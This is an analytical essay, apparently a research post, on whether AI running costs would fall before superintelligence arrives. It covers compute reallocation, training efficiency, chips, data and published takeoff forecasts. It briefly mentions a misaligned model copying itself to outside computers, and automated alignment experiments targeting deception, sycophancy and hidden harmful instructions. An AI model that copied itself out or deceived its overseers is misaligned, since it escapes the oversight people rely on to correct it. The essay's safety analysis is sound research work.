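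But AI researchers might invent a system that learns new jobs as it goes, as people do. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, since evolution produced human learning without testing it on corporate law or drone design. Researchers could try out a learning method on unfamiliar games, old scientific data and new kinds of software, and see how quickly it improved. Nobody knows whether success on those tests would carry over to running a company, but researchers would have more evidence than a fixed set of benchmarks would give them.

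A system that learned on the job would still need real experience, but perhaps much less than Reed expects. If a million copies each spent one day at a different company and shared what they learned, together they would have a million days of experience. AI companies also already have contact with other businesses, since they sell their systems to them. Reed accepts that AI companies could also recreate parts of the economy themselves by building factories and recording the workers, though that would be slow and expensive.

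Reed's argument is weakest for AI research. An AI company can see whether a new training method produces a better model, and Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from using its own coding tools. A workforce could therefore become superhuman at designing AI long before anything it designed was superhuman at politics or medicine. Redwood Research adds that an AI with several ways to reach a goal may not be held back much by weakness in one field. Where a goal does depend on practice in the outside world, more researchers can't always shorten the wait, since a drug trial, for example, can take years.

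## Using efficiency gains to train a much larger system

A company might also reach superintelligence without inventing a new kind of AI, by training a familiar kind on a much larger scale. Developers have usually got more capable systems by putting more effective compute into training, and the amount depends on three things:

effective compute = computing power assigned to the run × length of the run × training efficiency

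The company could give the training run more computing power by reassigning chips that now run AI systems or by getting new ones. It could also train for longer or make training more efficient. These gains multiply, so using twice the computing power for twice as long makes the run four times as large.

Nobody knows how large the training run would have to be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden consider an AI researcher that beats the best human by twice as much as the best human beats the median employee of an AI company. They estimate very roughly that it would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first fully automated researchers did. Such a system would be superintelligent at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else.

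### Moving chips to training

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses 50% of its compute to run 2 million AI researchers, 40% for experiments and 10% for training. Runtime efficiency then improves a thousandfold, and the company decides that 20 million researchers are enough. They need only 0.5% of its compute (50% × 10 ÷ 1,000), which frees 49.5%. If all of that goes to training, the training share rises from 10% to 59.5%, and the next run can be about six times as large.

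| Gain in runtime efficiency | Compute needed for 20 million researchers | Compute available for training | Size of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| 100-fold | 5% | 55% | 5.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.5% | 59.5% | 5.95 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 60% | 6 |

However cheap the AI researchers become, moving their chips gives less than one order of magnitude. The most it can multiply the training run by is

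1 + (share used to run AI ÷ share used for training),

which here is 1 + 50 ÷ 10 = 6. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency, because by then the company has already moved nearly all the chips it can.

A sixfold increase also depends on a larger run needing no extra experiments. If the company kept its starting ratio of four units of compute for experiments to one for training, training would get about 20% of the total and the run would only double in size.

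Real companies' spending suggests limits of a similar size. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on running its models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about 7% of all the compute, to the runs that produced released models. If OpenAI had moved everything it spent on running models to those training runs, they would have been just under five times as large. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI. If a tenth of the $4.1 billion went to final runs, the limit for Anthropic would be between seven and eight times.

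The example's 10% starting share is reasonable by this standard. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 12.3% of spending on compute for research and development at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

A yearly average also doesn't show how many chips a company uses during a training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that OpenAI rented an average of about 250,000 that year. Even if OpenAI had used all of them to train GPT-4.5, the run could have been only about 2.5 to 6 times as large.

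The 50% for AI researchers is much harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues say no data exist on the share of research spending that goes to running AI for research. OpenAI has published only how much AI its researchers use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, and the median is above $600 a day. Some researchers use far more than that. If the average is $3,000 a day, every thousand researchers would use about $1.1 billion of AI a year, or roughly 2% of the $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

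The share of compute used by AI researchers would presumably grow as AI took over more of the work, but Dean still forecasts only 5% to 10% for a heavily automated company in 2027. If training took 20%, freeing all the AI researchers' compute would make the training run at most one and a half times as large. The company could free more by serving its customers with fewer chips, provided that they didn't use more AI as it became cheaper. Dean also expects most of the AI researchers to run on chips specialised for running models, which might be less useful for training.

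More compute for research also doesn't always lead to bigger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Under strong market pressure, OpenAI probably chose not to spend the extra time and compute on a larger run.

### Making training more efficient

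If reaching superintelligence takes a millionfold increase in effective compute and reallocating chips provides a sixfold increase, a further increase of about 170,000 times is needed. With a fixed stock of chips, nearly all of that has to come from training efficiency.

Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues put recent efficiency gains between threefold a year for the main phase of training and tenfold a year for the whole process. A 170,000-fold gain would take about eleven years at the lower rate and about five at the higher. If the AI workforce made progress ten times as fast, it would take between six and thirteen months.

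There may be enough room for such a gain, since Davidson and Houlden put the limit on capability improvements 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. For example, they think better-chosen training data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient as a human's, and escaping the brain's physical constraints could add a factor of 3 to 100. Some AI methods are impossible in a brain, such as reusing the same numerical values in many parts of a network.

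A thousandfold gain in runtime efficiency might not make training much more efficient. Lowering a finished model's precision or adding a draft model doesn't speed up the main training run, and training a small model on extra text increases the compute needed for training. Distillation doesn't help much either, because a larger and more capable model has to learn things it can't learn from any existing model.

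Some savings in running models also apply to training them. Better low-level code can speed up the arithmetic in both, and sparse models need fewer operations for both. Reinforcement learning benefits directly from more efficient running, because the model spends much of its training attempting problems. If those attempts took 80% of a run's compute and then needed only a thousandth as much, the whole run would use about a fifth of the compute it did before. If they took 20%, the run would still use about 80%. The savings also have to work on the new model, so a method that makes only small models more efficient won't help to train a large one.

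### Letting the run last longer

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. GPT-4.5's run probably took between 90 and 165 days. Extending a run from three months to nine would triple its size, and combining this with the sixfold gain from moving chips would make it 18 times as large.

Much longer training runs don't make sense while technology is improving quickly. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a weaker model than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimated limit to about nine months, and expects the leading developers' runs to reach that length in 2027, give or take two years.

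The limit follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a company wants a new system by a certain date and can't change its software or chips once training starts. Starting a month earlier gives it another month of training but older technology for the whole run. If technology improves at a continuous rate of g a year, the best length is 1/g years. With software improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, that is

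1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years,

or about 8.6 months.

In a software-only explosion, the chips stop improving but the software improves much faster. If training efficiency doubled every month, the best length for a training run would be about six weeks. A nine-month run would end with about 3% as much effective compute as a six-week run finishing on the same day, because it would have started with software from seven and a half months earlier. Longer runs therefore stop helping when training efficiency is improving fastest. Companies can reduce this disadvantage by changing some of the software during a run, and Epoch AI thinks they can also add new chips partway through.

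### Retraining during an explosion

An intelligence explosion might require training many new systems in sequence, which would take time. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson examines how much this would slow progress, starting from training runs of about three months, and reaches two rather different answers.

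The more optimistic analysis assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. Davidson estimates that software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to train an equally capable system with half the compute, in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer. Retraining makes a much bigger difference in an extreme case where one doubling of software would otherwise have been enough, because it raises the number to two.

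The other answer comes from a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. Half the training compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI continuously. At first the better algorithms make little difference, because the earlier 100 days of training still account for most of what the system has learned. After 60 days, its total effective training compute has risen by only 60%.

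| Doublings of software before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The table shows how long the AI's capabilities take to reach infinity in the model, where infinity stands in for whatever limit would stop them in reality. With a 100-day first run, an explosion within ten months requires the pace to double in fewer than two doublings, well below Davidson's estimate of five. According to the note, such a fast explosion is therefore unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter. However, the ten-month figure depends on the model and its assumptions, and the note expresses little confidence in its methods.

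Neither calculation includes gains that come without training a new system. While a new system trained, the AI workforce could keep growing as the existing system became cheaper to run, and better tools or further training could improve that system. Forethought's note says that large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion. Chan and colleagues also suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but think it is unclear how far that could go.

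The efficiency stage could therefore end in less time than it takes to retrain a leading model several times. If the company took this route, the superintelligence stage would still have to wait for at least one large training run. The wait would be weeks or months if one run was enough.

Five months after the note, Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation by requiring one more doubling of software each time progress doubled in speed. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress, the figures were 19% and 17%. One reason retraining didn't lower the chances is that the same rule also applies in reverse. When progress slows, the company can use longer training runs, which makes the slowdown less sharp.

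The extra doubling also matters little when acceleration is already gradual. Davidson and Houlden give five doublings as their rough median, but the median values in their main model imply about 20, and adding one more to 20 changes almost nothing. Their simulation is more informative about average progress over a year than about the wait for one particular run.

### Getting new chips

The quickest way for a company to get more chips is to buy or rent existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it had obtained all the rest, its supply would have grown about 7- to 10-fold, but a company could realistically get only a fraction of that.

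The total supply of chips is also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose own supply grew at that rate would gain more from two years of new chips than from the sixfold reallocation in the example. But larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and completion. It estimates that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035.

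A large AI workforce could try to shorten these delays or design better chips. Forethought describes two feedback loops through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips then allow more AI research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots supply the raw materials and build and run the factories, and the additional chips run more AI.

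After the design work for a better chip technology is done, factories need months to adopt the new process and many more months to produce enough chips to matter. Changes that work with existing factory equipment avoid the first delay. The second may be shorter when production is growing fast. In Dean's forecast, chips made during 2027 provide 60% of all AI computing power at the end of that year, so a better design could spread through most of the supply fairly quickly.

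The production loop is slower because it takes years to build a chip factory. More factories also wouldn't help if other parts were scarce, and Dean expected the main bottlenecks through 2027 to be the high-speed memory that AI chips need and the packaging that connects it to the processor. AI designers would have to improve the whole supply chain, and Dean predicted only a small effect by the end of 2027, with the average new chip 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 instead of 2.2 times.

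Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip technology and finally production. AI companies have plenty of data on their own software work. Chip research is harder to automate because it relies on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass from person to person. Production also requires capable robots. If the hardware feedback loops did start, Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that production could grow by another five using energy available on Earth.

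An intelligence explosion can use new chips and still be a software explosion. A company that rents another company's data centre doesn't change the world's supply, and chips ordered years earlier would have arrived anyway. AI might even be designing chips while software still accounts for nearly all the progress, because software improvements take effect sooner. On Forethought's definitions, the process stops being a software explosion once rapid progress also depends on AI-driven improvements in chips. It would then rely on chipmakers in several countries, which would spread power more widely.

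Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software will improve rapidly for about three orders of magnitude and then slow down, and that a slower explosion involving chips will follow. In the two-stage scenario, the company would have a huge workforce of cheap AI researchers but not enough effective compute to train a superintelligence, and would have to wait for hardware to provide the rest.

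### Finding enough training data

A larger run usually needs more data. By the Chinchilla study's rule, data should grow with the square root of training compute, so six times the compute requires about 2.4 times the data. If a millionfold gain in effective compute worked the same way as a millionfold increase in chips, it would require a thousand times the data.

Chan and colleagues expect the internet to provide too little new data after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate good work to a system that is already better than they are. But better algorithms can learn more from the same data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. If so, data might not limit the training run at all.

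Gains in runtime efficiency could directly help train a larger system, because AI can produce training data for its successor. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem only once in 10,000 attempts. With a thousandfold gain in runtime efficiency, finding each correct solution takes a thousandth of the compute, and the company can train the next model on the solutions. The same approach works for AI research when agents can test whether a change helps. Dean forecasts that a leading company will use 20% of its compute in 2027 to generate data, more than twice as much as it uses to run AI researchers.

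But this compute isn't available for the training run itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past. They acknowledge this may be too optimistic if companies have to spend heavily on making data.

Making data is also much harder in fields where answers are difficult to check. Chan and colleagues cite biology as a field where progress may depend on slow, expensive feedback from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If good data exists only for narrow capabilities, even a much larger training run might not produce a system that surpasses people at most other work.

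## Whether efficiency would come before superintelligence

Once AI can do all of a company's research, the company has to decide whether to cut the AI's running costs first, improve its ability first, or work on both from the start. The growth equation can't show which of these would happen, because it holds ability constant.

### Why running costs might come first

Cutting running costs gives AI researchers the clear target of doing the same work in less chip time. AI agents already do best at research when they have a fixed score to improve. They can test many savings with little compute and start using them the same day, whereas a more capable model usually needs harder tests and a new training run. Efficiency work is therefore likely to produce gains sooner than capability work in the first weeks after full automation.

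Early efficiency gains would also make it easier to improve AI capabilities later. In Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, the automated researchers first find ways to run models with much less compute, which lets them run 100 times as many experiments on topics such as new kinds of reinforcement learning. Experiments on the main phase of training would benefit much less.

In the Redwood Research post on effective compute, Greenblatt points out that a company trying to fit several generations of AI into one year would have to shorten its training runs, which also favours smaller and faster models, at least for a while. Some tasks gain more from extra workers than from smarter ones. And some discoveries would make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable, whatever the company wanted.

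Smaller models are faster as well as cheaper. *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* assumes that cutting a model's running cost by some factor raises its speed by at least the cube root of that factor, so a model that costs a tenth as much runs more than twice as fast. It finds that AI labour grows about as fast as algorithms improve when both cost and speed are counted. On that estimate, a company loses little by using algorithmic improvements to make its AI researchers cheaper rather than more capable.

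Data may also be a reason for efficiency to come first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes software progress as getting the same ability from less compute and less data, which doesn't require a growing supply of data. To go beyond human level, AI would have to make better data than any that exists, since people could no longer provide the examples. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. A company that only wants a cheaper version of a human-level AI researcher has an easier job, since it already has a model to copy.

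### Why ability might come first

Many discoveries, such as better network designs, can make AI either cheaper or more capable, and companies have often used them to build a better model. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a leading company's efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Amodei calls this a "compute multiplier", which the article explains as a better model for the same compute. The article expects AI workforces to grow to hundreds of thousands while their members get smarter every month.

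More copies may also be of little use to a company that already has millions, because they would all need chips for their experiments. A better researcher gets more out of each experiment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls this skill "research taste" and defines it as being good at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The forecasters expect it to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. They criticise Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into a number of parallel workers, which they find a much less natural unit.

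A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. With Davidson and Houlden's median payoff to extra labour, ten times as many researchers make progress about twice as fast, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold software gain spent entirely on ability would add about 1.35 standard deviations, and that about three standard deviations separate the median employee of an AI company from its best few researchers. If the best get m times as much from the same experiments as the median, the gain in ability multiplies the pace of progress by

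m^(1.35/3) = m^0.45.

| What the best researchers achieve, compared with the median | Pace of progress if the gain goes into ability | Pace if it goes into ten times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4.7 times as much | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 2.8 | 2 |

Running more copies and increasing ability are equally good uses when the best researchers achieve a little under five times as much as the median. Aschenbrenner says that some researchers make ten times as much progress as others with the same compute, which would favour ability, but this is an insider's impression and nobody has measured it carefully. The calculation may overstate the benefit of copies, because a tenfold gain in training efficiency may yield only three times as many. It may also overstate the benefit of ability, because it assumes that the company gets the better researchers immediately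 and that extra skill is worth as much beyond the human range as within it.

Competition probably also pushes companies to make their models more capable, since they sell their models as well as using them, and a company with the second-best model can lose customers. But customers also care about price, and competing companies don't always train the most capable model they could, as GPT-5's smaller final training run shows.

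Diminishing returns are a good reason to expect a mixture of work on efficiency and ability, as Ord does. As the easy efficiency gains run out, an additional researcher achieves more by working on ability, and the reverse is true when gains in ability become hard to find. A company would work on only one of them for long if progress on the other was impossible or nearly worthless.

### Four possible orders

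Even a company working on both efficiency and superintelligence could achieve large efficiency gains first, because a new model takes time to train. A hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency is between six and seven doublings. For that gain to happen during a three-month training run, running costs would have to halve every two weeks, or every six weeks if the run took nine months.

At Tadepalli's pooled rate, they halve about every nine months. If full automation made this eight times as fast (Davidson and Houlden's median for the initial speed-up in software progress), a hundredfold gain would take about seven and a half months. If the next model took three months to train, there would be time for only a sixfold gain before it arrived, and that model would probably be more capable as well as cheaper.

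The table sets out what each order would require.

| Order | r for runtime efficiency | Value of better researchers compared with more researchers | Length of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Above 1, or lower with a very large initial speed-up | Low, with the best achieving less than about five times as much as the median | Long enough for costs to fall a long way during one run |
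| Ability first | Well below 1, so savings soon run out | High | Short, or unnecessary because further training of the same model is enough |
| Both together | Close to r for improvements in ability | Near the break-even point | Short enough to bring regular new models, each cheaper and more capable |
| Efficiency, then a wait for new chips | High enough for a large early gain, then below 1 | High, but the company can't train better researchers on the chips it has | Any length, because even the longest useful run is too small |

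A long, separate efficiency stage requires several conditions to hold at once. On fixed chips, r for running costs may well be below 1, so the stage would probably depend on the initial jump in labour. Better researchers would also have to be worth fairly little, yet the final step of the scenario requires the company to care a great deal about ability. Both can be true if the company plans ahead, for example by accepting slower gains in ability for six months to have a hundred times the workforce afterwards.

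The scenario with a wait for chips requires less, since efficiency has to improve a lot but doesn't have to keep accelerating. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes two ways this could happen. Returns to research might be below 1 from the start, or they might start above 1 and fall before anyone has built a superintelligence. Either way, progress would then depend on slower feedback loops through chips and manufacturing. Reed would add that more chips might not be enough, because the company could still lack practice in the outside world.

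Efficiency and capability seem most likely to improve together, with efficiency ahead for the first few months. That early lead could be large enough to matter, since even a sixfold efficiency gain would raise the number of AI researchers from 2 million to 12 million.

### The order in published forecasts

Aschenbrenner's scenario comes closest to putting efficiency before superintelligence. It begins with AI doing the work of about 100 million human researchers, which the huge stock of chips expected by 2027 makes possible. The first algorithmic innovation these AI researchers work on makes them 10 or 100 times as fast, and superintelligence comes later. However, the speed-up is one project within a single, very rapid process.

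The main precedent for Aschenbrenner's forecast is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that matched the original GPT-4 on reasoning benchmarks a year later and ran about ten times as fast. But Google had to train a new model to achieve this, so automated researchers couldn't necessarily repeat it in days. Aschenbrenner also cites a nearly thousandfold fall over two years in the running costs for a fixed score on a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's later estimate, which covers AI more generally, implies a fall of only 25- to 100-fold in that time. However, recent estimates of algorithmic progress in the main phase of training are similar to Aschenbrenner's figure of about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.

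Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imply a different order in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies AI 2027. They assume that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase, then forecast the later milestones.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed of software progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times |
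| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

From the first milestone, the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best coder. The forecast therefore starts with a large, fast workforce, and the later research milestones keep the same requirements for copies and speed while each agent becomes more skilled. Both figures of 30 are minimums, so costs could also be falling, but the forecast doesn't track this.

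Efficiency comes first in one of the cases Kokotajlo and Lifland considered. They gave a 30% chance that the additional skills a superhuman researcher needs would take more compute to train than the superhuman coder did. The company would then have to make training more efficient before it could train the researcher. They guessed that humans would need 2 to 15 years to achieve those efficiency gains without AI's help. They were even less certain about the later steps. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

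No company has fully automated AI research, so neither forecast's order of events has had a real test. Aschenbrenner expected early versions of an automated researcher in 2026 or 2027 and full automation a year or two later. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic roughly fit the first of those predictions. AI 2027's first milestone is still three months away.

In the AI Futures Model, published at the end of 2025, AI automates coding first and research taste second, and then the explosion begins. The coding stage resembles an efficiency stage in one respect, since the company gets far more labour while its research judgment improves much less. This kind of labour appears to have limited value in the model, because better coding matters less as the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest explosions usually happen because better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed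 quicker than the last.

With the median values, improvements in AI's research taste alone aren't enough to make doublings speed up, and each takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the version of the model used for AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The median values give slower doublings mostly because they include a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. That estimate depends on judgment as well as data.

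In some simulations, progress stalls and reaching superintelligence takes more compute, which matches the sequence that ends with a wait for chips. That wait might be fairly short. Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

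Of these three, only *Takeoff Forecast* specifies copies, speed and research skill separately. It can't show which would improve first, though, because it holds the requirements for copies and speed constant. The AI Futures Model lets research taste improve separately from coding labour. Greenblatt's exchange rates let copies, speed and ability vary, but Greenblatt chose one plausible mixture and didn't work out the best order.

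METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, while research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. The model produces these results without superhuman research taste, which gives some support to the idea that large efficiency gains don't require a leap in judgment. But it assumes that compute keeps growing, so it offers little guidance about what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

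### What past progress suggests

So far, efficiency and ability have improved together. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, while the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen severalfold a year. Each level of ability was expensive at first, and by the time it became cheap, the best systems were more capable. For there to be a separate efficiency stage, ability would instead have to stay near the human level while costs fell far.

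Efficiency might be more likely to come first if the supply of chips were fixed. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a rise in ability of 14 points a year corresponds to effective training compute growing about 8.6-fold a year. If training efficiency accounts for threefold growth a year, software contributes about 7 of the 14 points. Software accounts for more of the fall in running costs, about three-quarters (measured in doublings) on Gundlach and colleagues' figures for open-weight models. So if chips had stopped improving and growing in number, progress in ability would have slowed by about half, and the fall in running costs by only about a quarter.

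These fractions are rough, because the price estimate has a wide margin of error and some of the past software gains needed bigger training runs. Still, they suggest that past progress understates how far efficiency could pull ahead with a fixed stock of chips.

Humans also led the research behind this progress and decided how to use the gains. AI systems doing this research may have different strengths. If they are much better at speeding up code than at inventing learning methods, efficiency would improve faster than ability, whereas a rapid improvement in their research taste would favour ability.

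One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that a software-only explosion probably depends on some mental resource that humans can barely increase but AI can, such as the ability to reach good theories from very few experiments. The commenter compares forecasting an explosion from human research to predicting how fast COVID-19 would spread from the years before it existed. The post's author replies that early AI researchers may work much like a large human workforce, so past returns should be a reasonable guide to the beginning of an explosion but a poor one to its later stages. If so, the record of human research is more useful for judging the efficiency stage, which would come at the beginning, than for judging what follows.

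Labour and compute have grown together, so better evidence would separate their effects. According to the post's author, strong evidence for a software-only explosion would be progress that kept accelerating after chip supplies neared their limits, or academics with only a few chips who kept making important discoveries. Neither would show whether efficiency or ability comes first. A company could test this by measuring how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks becomes between two major training runs, and how much better its best model gets at harder research in the same period.

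## What could be done between the two stages

If running costs fall first, a company will have an enormous AI workforce before anyone has a superhuman system. It could use that workforce to build the next model as fast as possible. Or it could hold its AI's ability steady for a while and use the workforce for alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), computer security, defences against disease, and tools that help people make decisions together.

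This plan combines proposals by people who didn't have a separate efficiency stage in mind. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the most protective uses of AI, but not for holding general ability steady. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself.

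The order in which new abilities arrive can matter more than the dates. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that when AI is improving quickly, speeding up a protective technology by a few weeks could make it arrive before the threat it protects against. For example, it would help if good systems for stopping people from synthesising dangerous viruses were in place before AI could design such viruses.

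MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an aligned superintelligence could not solve all these problems later, because some will arise before it exists and some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions, work only if people begin before the explosion. They imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Holding AI's ability steady would give people time to think and AI researchers time to work.

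### What the workforce would work on

Some of the AI researchers would study alignment and ways of monitoring AI systems. Others would protect the company's computers, because a thief who copied the model could run the same kind of workforce, and a misaligned model might try to copy itself to outside computers. Better security might also make companies more willing to agree not to race.

AI labour should help cyber defence more than medical defence. Chan and colleagues note that attacks and defences in software can both move at the speed of AI. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In medicine, a short interval would therefore be best spent on mostly digital work, such as building software that looks for early signs of an outbreak.

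For collective decisions, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI systems that forecast new technologies, check facts, find agreements that several parties would accept, and verify that everyone is following a treaty. They warn that coordination tools could also help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible.

Whoever controls the company's chips would decide how much of this happens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want supporters of these projects to win over company leaders and governments in advance, and to prepare the datasets and tests that AI researchers would need. They argue that one group can usually speed up a helpful technology without anyone's permission, while delaying a dangerous one may require a consensus. By that reasoning, holding AI ability steady would be harder than speeding up the helpful projects.

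### What three months could be worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs AIs equivalent to 2 million human researchers and assigns 20% of them to a safety problem that 1,000 people work on today. In three months, the equivalent of 400,000 researchers would do 100,000 researcher-years of work, as much as the 1,000 people would do in a century, though they would make less than a century of progress.

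The first adjustment is for work that can't be split up. The AI workforce is 400 times as large as the human one, so if λ is 0.7, progress is 400^0.7 ≈ 66 times as fast, and three months bring about 17 years of progress at the human pace. If the researchers also have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, Davidson and Houlden's median exponent for extra labour, 0.3, is a better guide. Progress is then 400^0.3 ≈ 6 times as fast, and three months bring about a year and a half of progress.

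The second discount is for waiting. Suppose a share w of a project's duration goes on things that no researcher can hurry, such as a clinical trial. If the rest of the project goes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s).

The table shows how much ordinary progress the company gets from its three months.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Few limits on experiments (s = 66) | Limited chips for experiments (s = 6) |
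|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 18 months |
| 10% | 26 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even hundreds of thousands of researchers can only about double its speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less.

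A longer interval also helps more than a larger workforce. With a payoff of 0.3 and no waiting, cutting the safety share from 20% to 2% only halves progress. Extending the interval from three months to nine triples progress, and matching that by adding researchers would take about 39 times as many. A company that assigned many researchers to safety but kept training its next model at full speed would lose most of this benefit.

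These figures are probably too generous, because they don't account for ideas getting harder to find. They also rest on the assumption that AI is as good at safety research as a human expert.

### Experiments with automated safety researchers

AI agents can already do some kinds of alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced several faults in language models, including political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Two larger experiments at Anthropic followed.

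In April, Anthropic introduced the first in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asking whether alignment research can keep up now that models help to build their successors. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small models and scored each method by how much of the gap between them it closed. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

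Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could invent new methods and check their scores as often as they liked.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another of their methods failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and data.

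In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the second experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. They gave each failure to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tested each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

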